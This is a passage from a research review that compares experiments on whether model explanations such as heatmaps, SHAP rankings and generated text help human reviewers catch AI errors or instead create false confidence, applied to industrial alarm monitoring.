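The closest industrial comparison is *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026). It assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to either a language-model chat or a dashboard for three manufacturing tasks of increasing difficulty. Neither was consistently more accurate. Participants didn't prefer the chat as the only basis for later decisions, and the study concludes that complex decisions still benefit from charts that stay on the screen. However, the study compared two ways of getting information from factory data, not two explanations of the same alarm.

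*Fool Me Once?* (2024) has a design closer to what this question needs, but it studied medicine. It gave clinicians advice from a model with a written explanation, a heatmap or both. Written explanations alone led to severe overreliance, but they could help when clinicians also had the heatmap. Reading scans differs from monitoring a pump, but clinicians and operators both have to decide how far to trust advice that may be wrong.

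Other experiments add text without replacing a chart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without the text and 37.7% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The text made people more willing to accept advice, but there was no sign it helped them tell good advice from bad.

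*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether a written narrative made SHAP results more useful for predicting how a model's output would change. The predictions were right 58% of the time with the narrative and 53% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence was close to its maximum either way.

The evidence is too limited to conclude that text is generally worse than a chart. A language model may improve on a chart, for example by suggesting the cooling line when the ranking puts the bearing first. But the medical result is a good reason to keep the chart alongside the text. If the trends and the tool's own diagnosis stay on the screen, a reviewer who reads in the text that cooling flow is normal can check the flow meter before ordering a bearing.

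## Do reviewers catch more model errors when they see explanations?

Reviewers sometimes catch more model errors when they see explanations, but explanations have mainly helped by making reviewers less likely to reject correct predictions. In the best industrial experiment, factory workers who saw heatmaps caught slightly more of the model's errors than workers who didn't, and they were much less likely to reject correct predictions. In a companion experiment, radiologists with heatmaps also rejected fewer correct predictions, but they caught fewer of the model's errors.

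A reviewer can accept a wrong prediction or override a correct one. When a model is usually right, reviewers have far more chances to override a correct prediction, so an explanation can raise overall accuracy by reducing wrongful overrides without helping anyone catch an error. The two kinds of mistake therefore need to be counted separately.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran the industrial experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In a task copied from their real inspection work, workers looked at photographs of 200 circuit boards and approved or rejected each one. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board.

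Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison, along with the model's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the board differed most from faultless ones.

The model resembles the monitors that learn normal operation. It learned only from photographs of faultless boards and scored each new board by its similarity to them. The heatmap shows where similarity is low, so it is roughly the visual equivalent of a raw-error ranking.

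Of the 56 workers who took part, six ran out of time, one approved every board, and one did far worse than the rest. The researchers excluded these eight under rules they had set in advance. The remaining 48 workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Of these, 22 saw only the score and 26 saw both the score and the heatmap.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
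| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

The heatmap raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing them down. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected, so the 28 defective boards together count as much as the 172 faultless ones.

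Five of the six workers who ran out of time saw only the score, so removing them could have distorted the comparison. The preprint of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports the result for all 56 workers, and the gap is slightly larger, at 8.1 points.

One researcher's present address is EthonAI, which sells AI inspection software, and another received funding from Siemens. But the team registered its hypotheses before the experiment and published its code, which leaves less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

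### Where the gain came from

The paper doesn't divide the gain between the two kinds of mistake, but the preprint lists the model's errors, so the split can be calculated. The calculation below is not the researchers' own.

The model was right about 195 boards and wrong about five, with three false alarms and two missed defects. Workers with the score alone overrode 6.5% of the correct predictions, or about 12.7 boards each, while those with heatmaps overrode 1.4%, or about 2.7. Workers with the score alone accepted 13.6% of the five wrong predictions, or 0.7 of a board each, while those with heatmaps accepted 3.1%, or 0.2.

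Each worker's mistakes therefore fell from about 13.4 to 2.9 per 200 boards. Roughly 95% of that drop came from fewer wrong overrides, and the rest, about half a mistake per worker, came from catching more of the model's errors.

The split is different for balanced accuracy because a mistake on a defective board lowers it by 1.8 points and a mistake on a faultless one by only 0.3. Workers who saw only the score overrode an average of 4.3 of the model's five wrong predictions. Three of the five were false alarms and two were missed defects, so these workers must have caught at least 1.3 of the missed defects on average. Heatmaps could have helped workers catch at most 0.7 more, which would account for about 1.2 of the 7.7 points.

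Workers with heatmaps found about three more defects each, 26 instead of 23. By the same reasoning, the model had already flagged at least 2.3 of those three, and workers with only the score had approved them anyway. A likely reason is that a low score doesn't show where to look, as a heatmap does. With only the score, a worker who spends five seconds on a board may miss one small component facing the wrong way and conclude that the model is mistaken.

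The heatmap may have helped workers by showing where the defect was, without giving them much insight into the model. Senoner and colleagues point out that the heatmap didn't make the model more accurate, but it did give workers a location, which the score had left out. Comparing the heatmap with a plain picture of how the board differs from a faultless one, with no AI score, would help show how much of the benefit depended on explaining the model.

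The evidence on catching model errors is thin because it rests on five boards that the model got wrong. The percentages imply that the 22 workers with only the score accepted 15 wrong predictions in 110 decisions, while the 26 with heatmaps accepted 4 in 130. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.007), so it is unlikely to be due to which workers happened to get the heatmap, but it could be due to which boards the model happened to get wrong. Catching model errors also wasn't among the researchers' four registered hypotheses, which covered overall accuracy, its variation between people, and whether people follow correct predictions.

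Wrong overrides fell by nearly 80% with heatmaps, but workers' average rating of whether they could trust the AI was almost the same, at 5.0 out of 7 with heatmaps and 4.9 with the score alone. A questionnaire would therefore have missed most of the change in behaviour. The Boxberg and VIPER studies relied largely on ratings, which may also fail to show whether people accept or reject the right alarms.

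### The same boards, without the experience

Senoner and colleagues repeated the task online with people who had no inspection experience. After dropouts and exclusions, 430 of the 861 who started remained. This version added a third group that saw the boards with no AI help. The researchers had left this group out of the factory experiment so that the other two groups would have enough workers.

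Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with both the score and the heatmap. The heatmap also helped people catch the model's errors. They overrode 79.1% of its wrong predictions with the heatmap and 65.8% without it. The groups were much larger than in the factory, which makes the factory result more believable. But everyone saw the same five model errors, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps would help people catch others.

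Online participants who saw heatmaps performed slightly worse than factory workers who saw only the score. The heatmaps helped both groups but didn't replace knowing what a good board looks like.

### Radiologists and lung lesions

The medical experiment used a similar design with 113 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.5 years' experience. For each of 50 chest X-rays, they decided whether at least one lung lesion (an abnormal spot that may be cancer) was visible. Seven of the X-rays showed one. All the radiologists saw a score from the model, and 52 of them also saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced it. The model was again wrong about five X-rays, with three false alarms and two missed lesions.

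Heatmaps raised radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists followed 82.1% of the model's correct predictions with heatmaps and 72.4% without. But they overrode fewer of its wrong predictions with heatmaps (50.8%) than without (57.7%).

The table applies the earlier calculation to all three groups and gives the average number of mistakes per person.

| | Correct predictions overridden: score alone | With heatmap | Wrong predictions accepted: score alone | With heatmap |
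|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, 200 boards | 12.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Online participants, 200 boards | 13.8 | 9.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Radiologists, 50 X-rays | 12.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The radiologists' whole gain came from wrongly overriding the model less often, and it was slightly offset because they also accepted more of the model's errors. The share of model errors they rejected fell from 57.7% to 50.8%, but this drop could be due to chance. It is only about 1.6 standard errors even if every decision is treated as independent, which overstates the certainty, and Senoner and colleagues report no test of it. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch errors, and weak evidence that heatmaps made them catch fewer.

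The errors that radiologists accepted were mostly false alarms. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, or an average of 6.3 of the seven. The model had flagged only five, so radiologists caught at least 1.3 of the two it missed. With heatmaps, they accepted 2.5 wrong predictions on average, and at least 1.8 of those were false alarms. One possible explanation is that a bright patch on a healthy lung draws the radiologist's attention to one of the many faint shadows on an X-ray that could pass for a lesion, but the results don't show whether this happened.

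### Did the people improve on the model?

Both expert groups did worse than the model alone when they saw only a score. Balanced accuracy was 7.0 points lower than the model's for the factory workers and 3.1 points lower for the radiologists. With heatmaps, both groups did slightly better than the model, by 0.7 and 1.6 points respectively. The online participants did worse than the model with either display.

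This fits the findings of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, mainly in decision tasks, and explanations made no significant difference. The Siemens result is therefore unusually favourable. Senoner and colleagues cite a hospital experiment in which explanations added only 1.5 points, though that experiment included deliberately biased models.

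The value of review also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Radiologists with heatmaps missed about 0.7 lesions and wrongly suspected 9.8 healthy patients, while the model alone would have missed two lesions and wrongly suspected three patients. The radiologists are the better choice if a missed lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false suspicion. With only the score, they wrongly suspected 13.8 patients, so a missed lesion would have to be more than about eight times as bad. A missed cancer is probably worse than that, so radiologists would be worth having even without heatmaps.

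In the factory, workers with heatmaps missed about two defects each, the same number as the model, but mostly different ones. They caught nearly all the defects the model missed, but approved an average of about 1.8 boards each that it had correctly flagged as defective.

Giving the reviewer the final say therefore let through some defects that the model had found. If the factory had instead rejected a board whenever either the worker or the model did, it would have missed at most 0.2 defects per 200 boards instead of 2.0, and rejected up to 3.7 good boards instead of 0.7. That would be better overall if missing a defect is more than about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a good board, assuming the workers would have judged the boards the same way. This is the same rule as adding a second reader for dismissed alarms, except that one of the readers is the model.

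### Why a circuit board is easier than a pump

A worker who follows a heatmap to a bright spot on a circuit board can usually see whether something is wrong there. If the spot is dust, the worker can override the model at once. The explanation doesn't have to be convincing, because the worker can see the evidence on the same screen and compare it with a faultless board.

Most sensor faults aren't like this. On the pump with the blocked cooling line, the temperature trend confirms that the bearing is hot but doesn't show why. A false alarm can be just as hard to reject, since the reviewer may need to send someone to check the machine first.

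Radiologists are probably a better comparison for plant reviewers. They can see the evidence, but it is ambiguous, and they can't operate on the patient to check. To see how much the choice of comparison matters, suppose a plant has 100 real alarms and 100 false ones in a year, and the percentages from each experiment apply there.

| | Real alarms dismissed: no heatmap | With heatmap | False alarms accepted: no heatmap | With heatmap |
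|---|---|---|---|---|
| If reviewers behave like the factory workers | 6.5 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| If they behave like the radiologists | 27.6 | 17.9 | 42.3 | 49.2 |

In the first case, the explanation reduces both kinds of mistake. In the second, it prevents about ten missed faults but leads to seven more unnecessary interventions. Most plants would accept that trade too, but their managers should expect wasted inspections to increase.

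These numbers are only illustrative. The workers and radiologists judged every image, including those the model had cleared, whereas a plant reviewer normally sees only the alarms. In each experiment, two of the model's five errors were missed defects or lesions, which would have raised no alarm in a plant. The models also correctly classified 97.5% of the boards and 90% of the X-rays. A reviewer whose monitor raises mostly false alarms might learn to dismiss them, with or without an explanation.

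Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only heatmaps on images. They suggest that other researchers test SHAP and LIME on structured data, which would include sensor readings.

### A simulated chemical plant

Experiments closer to process monitoring have tested AI advice as a whole instead of explanations alone. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 participants on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had basic alarms and paper procedures, the second had prioritised alarms, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added AI suggestions.

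The AI detected a fault early, described its possible consequences and listed the steps to recover. The software took these steps from the usual procedure and shortened them to fit the situation. Such a suggestion is partly an explanation, since it shows the operator what has failed and why it matters.

Participants dealt with three faults. In the first two, the nitrogen supply that keeps a methanol tank pressurized failed in different ways. Participants with AI suggestions reacted faster and restored the pressure sooner than those with only on-screen procedures. They also had fewer alarms, probably because they acted earlier.

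The third fault was harder. A cooling problem set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Only a field operator could repair it, and the participant had to keep the reactor safe until the 18-minute test ended. The only significant difference was that participants with AI acknowledged more alarms, so the suggestions helped least with the hardest fault.

Error rates didn't differ significantly between these two groups in any of the three scenarios. An error meant failing to restore the pressure without a shutdown or, in the third scenario, letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Each group had 21 people left for the analysis, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The AI saved time, but the experiment provides no good evidence that the AI prevented errors.

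Alarm prioritisation was the only aid that came with a significantly lower error rate, and only in the third scenario (P = 0.034). The researchers made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, so one such result could be due to chance. The result is still a reason for a plant with frequent alarm floods to try prioritising its alarms before it buys an AI adviser.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared the same two displays, on-screen procedures with and without AI suggestions. Their 47 participants came from the same research project, and many are probably also in the larger study, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

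This paper shows why neither study can establish whether people catch wrong advice. The AI recommended exact control settings, such as a cooling temperature, and the researchers treated these as optimal. They measured each participant's error as the difference between the participant's setting and the recommended one, so someone who correctly overrode a bad recommendation would have scored worse than someone who followed it.

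People who stayed closer to the recommendations recovered faster, as one would expect if the recommendations were good. Separate parts of the software calculated a safe range and an exact setting, and the screen showed the setting only if it fell within the range. This safeguard may prevent some bad advice, but it doesn't test whether operators would catch bad advice themselves.

The paper also contradicts itself on important points. Its results give the group without AI a higher overall performance score, but its discussion says the AI group performed better. The abstract reports that AI increased situational awareness (people's understanding of what the plant was doing and would do next), but the results and discussion say it was lower with AI. The two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant.

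Lower awareness would be a serious problem, because a reviewer who isn't following the plant has little to check a wrong suggestion against. Eye tracking showed that people with AI looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. Some checked the suggestions against the procedures, and a few ignored the AI and relied on the procedures. The AI group's average therefore combines people who reviewed the advice with those who simply carried it out.

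Abbas and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system reduced their errors by 25%. This result is encouraging for decision support, but the experiment also compared having the system with not having it. An experiment can isolate the effect of an explanation only if both groups get the same advice, as they did at Siemens.

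### Few maintenance studies isolate the explanation

Many papers discuss explanations for maintenance staff. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reviews 63 journal articles from manufacturing, energy and transport, published between 2019 and early 2025. The review selected articles on systems that combine explanations with human involvement, so an article could qualify by proposing a display or asking users whether they like it, without measuring their decisions. The main gap it identifies is the lack of practical tests of generative AI, the newest source of explanations.

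A driving simulation at Mississippi State University has a more useful design. Participants drive a vehicle that begins to break down and must identify the fault with help from a predictive maintenance model. One group gets no explanation, another a chart, another text, and the last both. The researchers measure how accurately people identify the fault, how confident and satisfied they are, and how quickly they complete the drive without damaging the vehicle.

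Because every group has the model, a difference between groups should come from the explanation. The design also compares text with charts directly, and it measures both confidence and accuracy, which could show whether an explanation makes people more confident without making them more accurate. The work was completed in May 2026, but only the design is public so far. The design doesn't specify whether the model ever names the wrong fault.

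## When does an explanation create false confidence?

An explanation creates false confidence when it makes a reviewer more confident in a decision without making the decision more likely to be right. The risk is greatest when the explanation is easy to believe and hard to check. For example, if a pump's cooling line is blocked, a reviewer can quickly see that bearing temperature ranks first in the explanation, but finding the blockage means opening another trend or sending someone to look.

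Most of the evidence comes from studies of clinicians, students and online volunteers rather than plant staff. Only some of it separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the model's advice.

### How it happens

A reviewer who has found one plausible cause may stop looking for others. For example, if a hot bearing explains an alarm, the reviewer may not check the cooling. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly a plausible answer can affect experts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.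 Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

Some of the radiologists may have stopped looking, while others may have looked properly and then deferred to the AI, and the ratings don't show which happened. The experiment also didn't compare suggestions with and without an explanation.

Accepting an explanation also costs less than checking it. If a reviewer thinks an explanation is right with probability $p$, a check that takes $c$ hours and would prevent a mistake costing $L$ hours is worthwhile when

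$$(1-p)\,L > c .$$

Suppose checking the cooling line takes 1 hour and replacing the wrong part wastes 20. A reviewer who is 90% sure of the ranking expects the check to save 2 hours, so it is worth doing. If a well-written summary raises the reviewer's confidence to 97%, the expected saving falls to 0.6 hours and the check no longer seems worthwhile. But if the ranking is still right only 90% of the time, skipping the check loses the plant a net average of 1 hour per alarm.

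Making evidence easier to reach seems to make people check it more. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked people to judge an AI fact-checker and put its evidence one click away in the same window. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that the paper cites, people followed links to evidence on other websites no more than 28% of the time. The participants were online workers rather than experts, and the tasks differed between studies, so effort is only a likely reason for the gap. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on clinical decision support, reports that a high mental load makes people rely more on AI. If that is also true of operators, they will check least during a flood of alarms.

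Reviewers may also look only at the signals that the attribution ranks highly. Operators at Boxberg need the ranking because they can't open hundreds of trends. In the fact-checking study, the written explanations quoted the passages that supposedly mattered most. Only 55 to 57% of the people who saw these explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who didn't see them. Reading less is sensible if the passages are well chosen. But a reviewer who opens only the top-ranked trend for the pump will see a hot bearing and miss the low cooling flow.

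People may take an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, but software can produce a ranking or a written explanation as easily for a wrong prediction as for a correct one. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 online participants, who weren't experts in the tasks, the same charts with and without a written explanation. The text raised their trust in the predictions, which were the same in both cases.

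A certainty score can also create false confidence. In the fact-checking study, people used the AI's answer 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below. Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases. Participants therefore relied on the score even though it could not help them identify correct answers.

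### Clinicians with a biased model

The largest of these experiments to separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation is a medical trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They were fairly young, with a median age of 34.

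Each clinician read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They did two cases without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, the researchers used a standard model, and for the other three, they used a model they had deliberately given a systematic bias. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-rays.

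Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions caused most of the harm even without heatmaps, so the heatmaps didn't cause the false confidence. There is also no clear evidence that they reduced it, because the group that saw heatmaps did only about 2 points better, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Even a 7.2-point improvement would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm.

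This is worrying because some of the heatmaps showed that the model was using irrelevant information. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. For the heatmap to be useful, a clinician who noticed a highlighted bone would still have had to work out that the model was using it as a clue to the patient's age, and that this made the diagnosis unreliable.

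Control room operators will probably face a similar problem. Training and experience may not protect them from bad advice, and a faithful explanation may not help them notice a bad reason. If a monitor flags a pump as faulty because of a signal that happens to change with the season, an operator may see that signal in the ranking and not realise that it is a bad reason to suspect the pump.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to a plant. Half of the AI predictions came from a biased model, which would be an unusually high share for a monitor that a plant had tested. The clinicians also judged each case alone from a fixed set of information, whereas an operator can often watch a trend for another ten minutes, call a colleague or send someone to the machine. But operators have to run the plant at the same time, and the clinicians had nothing else to watch. The trial can't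 show which of these differences would matter more.

### What a low rate of misleading explanations leaves out

Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) tried to measure misleading explanations directly in a study of product inspection, *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*. They compared their own system, CONVAD, with Anomaly-OV and AnomalyGPT, two systems that use language models to describe defects.

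CONVAD scores a photograph for simple features such as "hole" or "uneven tone" and calculates an anomaly score from those scores. A feature's contribution is its score multiplied by a learned weight, and the explanation lists the features with the largest contributions. A separate part of the system makes a heatmap and can also raise an alarm. The feature scores determined the final answer in about 88 to 91% of cases. The heatmap part determined it in the rest, so the list of features didn't faithfully explain those alarms.

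The 32 participants were graduate students and researchers, and the study did not require inspection experience. They saw a product, the system's prediction and its explanation, then said whether the prediction looked correct and whether the explanation helped. The study collected 582 responses. An explanation counted as misleading if the participant rated it at least partly helpful but misjudged whether the prediction was correct.

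| | CONVAD | Anomaly-OV | AnomalyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, and the verdict was right | 73.5% | 60.7% | 33.2% |
| Helpful, but the verdict was wrong (misleading) | 3.1% | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Not helpful, or the participant was unsure | 23.5% | 27.6% | 48.4% |

The middle row probably understates how often AnomalyGPT's explanations mislead, because nearly half of its responses are in the bottom row and could never count as misleading. When participants found the explanation helpful and gave a definite verdict, they were wrong in 4% of responses for CONVAD, 16% for Anomaly-OV and 36% for AnomalyGPT. A plant would want to know how often a reviewer is wrong after finding an explanation useful, and these shares, calculated from the table, come closer to measuring that.

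A more basic problem with both sets of figures is that nobody judged the predictions without an explanation. Some of the wrong verdicts may therefore have had other causes, such as participants not knowing what a good circuit board looks like.

The misleading rate also depends on how often each system is wrong. Suppose two systems have equally persuasive explanations, and people accept half of their wrong predictions and reject none of their correct ones. If one system is wrong 6% of the time and the other 36%, their misleading rates will be 3% and 18%. Stropeni and colleagues did not control how many mistakes each system made, and they mostly used different images for each. They report detection scores for all three systems, but those scores measure how well a system separates normal products from defective ones overall, not how many wrong predictions the participants saw.

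The measure also combines two kinds of wrong verdict. The paper describes a misleading explanation as one that leads someone to trust a wrong prediction, but its formula also counts people who reject a correct one. In a plant, the first mistake could result in an unnecessary repair and the second in a missed fault, which have very different consequences.

Finally, the measure misses anyone who followed an explanation they had called unhelpful. This may be common, since people are not always good at judging what influenced them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose patients' doses of two drugs over 16 trials, sometimes with AI advice and sometimes with an explanation as well. The advice changed their prescriptions considerably, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. There was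 no correlation between how useful a doctor said the explanations were and whether they had changed that doctor's prescriptions.

CONVAD may still be the safest of the three systems, because the gap is large and its explanations are closely tied to most of its predictions. But if the responses were split evenly, the 3.1% comes from only about six responses, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often an explanation would mislead a factory inspector.

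### Why approval is weak evidence

In the same study, people called Anomaly-OV's explanations fully helpful slightly more often than CONVAD's (59.2% compared with 55.6%), but Anomaly-OV's misleading rate was nearly four times as high. A plant that chose between the two by asking users which explanations helped more would have picked the one with the higher misleading rate.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which is practical dependence on it because it performs consistently. Questionnaires mostly measure trust, but a plant needs to know whether its reviewers rely on the monitor when it is right and not when it is wrong.

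The study closest to plant maintenance is *Development and usability evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS prototype* (Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin, 2024), which tested maintenance planning software with nine maintenance experts from five Canadian mines. A CMMS is the system that holds a site's work orders. The participants planned a week of work for a fictional fleet of 17 machines twice, once with a conventional maintenance schedule and once with predictions of how many engine-hours each machine had left.

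The experts said they were fairly willing to rely on the predictions, with an average rating of 4.83 out of 7. They also ranked four levels of explanation. The simplest showed only the remaining engine-hours, and the others added, in turn, a confidence score, a written suggestion, and a graph of the likely remaining life. Six of the nine ranked the most detailed version first, and participants said more information would make their decisions better informed. Two found the graph hard to understand.

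This is good evidence about what maintenance experts want to see, but it doesn't show that the explanations would help them catch a bad prediction, because the study included none. The researchers had written the predictions in advance and presented them as reliable. The participants had planned work only with the version that showed a confidence score, so they ranked the graph without having used it for planning. They were willing to rely on the system if it gave suitable explanations, which was sensible given what they had seen. In a real mine, that willingness could become overreliance if the predictions got worse and the explanations still looked suitable.

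The study of generated text had a larger sample but the same gap. Truss and colleagues used seven charts, including SHAP plots and a heatmap of a circuit board, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write an explanation of each. With the text, participants' average agreement that they understood how the model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but their results were similar.

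The researchers then estimated how much of the gain in trust was linked to the gain in understanding. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of understanding went with 0.682 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.351 \times 0.682 \approx 0.239,$$

out of a total gain of 0.255. Nearly all of the extra trust therefore went with a feeling of understanding the model better. Whether people did understand it better is unknown. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have taught them something or merely created an illusion of understanding, and the calculation would look the same either way.

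The circuit-board example shows how easily an explanation can create false confidence. Its text explained the heatmap clearly, but also included how much heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy in the Siemens experiment. That improvement is real, but it is no reason to trust the prediction for the board on the screen. Perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points for this example, more than for any other. The researchers had asked the language model to include accuracy improvements where it could, so a plant that uses generated text should probably instruct the model to leave such promotional claims out of its alarms.

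People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most understanding and trust. This is encouraging if they learned something, but if they didn't, the text had the greatest effect on the people least able to notice a mistake in it.

Even a study that measures accuracy can miss false confidence. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but every piece of diagnostic advice in it was correct, so someone who accepted all of it would have got a perfect score. The mine study would have had the same problem if it had measured accuracy. Experts can also approve of poor reasoning when there are wrong answers to find, as they did when they rated language-model rationales for maintenance mostly favourably.

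### Explanations that didn't increase overreliance

The fact-checking study is the best evidence here that explanations don't always make people accept more errors. Each participant judged eight claims, each shown with an AI verdict, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

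| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's answer when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's answer when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so the explanations had no clear effect on overreliance or on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Explaining the verdict raised both figures by 3 or 4 points, and explaining the uncertainty lowered both. These shifts may be due to chance, but they look more like small changes in people's general willingness to accept the AI's answers than an improvement in judgement.

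Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations did no harm because they referred to particular passages in the evidence. Participants could see when a quotation didn't support the verdict, and some said that reading the explanation helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. In earlier studies the paper cites, explanations that summarised the case for a verdict persuaded people of wrong answers.

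The same approach seems promising for alarms. A reviewer can check "Bearing temperature has risen 12°C since Tuesday, see trend 4" by opening the trend, but "the bearing is showing signs of wear" gives them little to check. References to evidence can also mislead if the explanation includes only evidence that supports its conclusion. Warren and colleagues warn about this and add that it may be harder to notice when the documents are longer or more complex.

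The task was also easier than a plant review in that participants who had doubts could choose more research without penalty, and the instructions told them that the documents were reasonably reliable. Operators can't assume that a flow meter or an old work order is reasonably reliable.

Some participants gave more credit to evidence that contained statistics, even though they couldn't see its source. The exact percentages in a sensor ranking may have a similar effect.

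### Dismissing real alarms after many false ones

False confidence can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a real alarm. The review *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how clinicians may ignore important alerts after too many false ones, which it calls rejection bias. This doesn't offset overreliance. *MDEF-AI* reports that both problems exist in the same clinical settings, so a hospital or a plant may accept some bad advice and still ignore good advice. Both sources are about medicine, and neither shows how quickly a control-room operator would stop trusting a monitor.

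An operator can easily lose faith in a monitor whose performance hasn't changed. If one alarm in ten is real and alarms are independent, the chance that 20 in a row are false is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. After such a run, the operator may reasonably feel that the monitor is useless.

That operator would also be right nine times out of ten by dismissing every alarm. But at Scania's costs, any alarm with more than about a 2% chance of being real is worth acting on, so a reviewer can be excellent at spotting false alarms and still make an expensive mistake by dismissing a real one.

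Explanations might make reviewers less likely to dismiss correct alarms. Heatmaps at Siemens greatly reduced the number of correct predictions that workers rejected, but that model was nearly always right. When most alarms are false, most of the sensor rankings point to healthy equipment, and reviewers may learn to ignore them. A reviewer who already expects a false alarm can also usually find something odd in a long list of sensors to justify dismissing the alarm.

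An explanation is more useful if it looks different for real and false alarms. A ranking that looks much the same every time doesn't help the operator tell them apart. A note that the pump was starting up, by contrast, gives the operator a reason to dismiss that particular alarm. If the log shows no start-up or test, the operator has a reason to take the next alarm seriously, even after twenty false ones.

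### What separates the good results from the bad

None of these experiments varied the conditions one at a time, so any comparison between them is partly guesswork. The clearest difference is whether people could check the explanation. Siemens workers could check it at a glance, and fact-checkers could open the document. Radiologists had only an ambiguous X-ray to check against, and heatmaps showed no sign of helping them catch more errors.

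*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also had heatmaps. The added gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so there is little good evidence to compare.

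A reviewer who can see the model's evidence also needs to know what a bad reason looks like. The clinicians in the biased-model trial could see which parts of the X-ray the model had used, but that wasn't enough. A plant could help operators judge the model's reasons by showing how the sensors ranked in past cases of the same fault where someone had confirmed the cause. An operator who doesn't know why outdoor temperature matters could still see that it had never ranked first for a worn bearing.

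The evidence also has to be independent of the model, so a gauge reading or a site visit is better than a second chart of the same signal, even if the chart is quicker.

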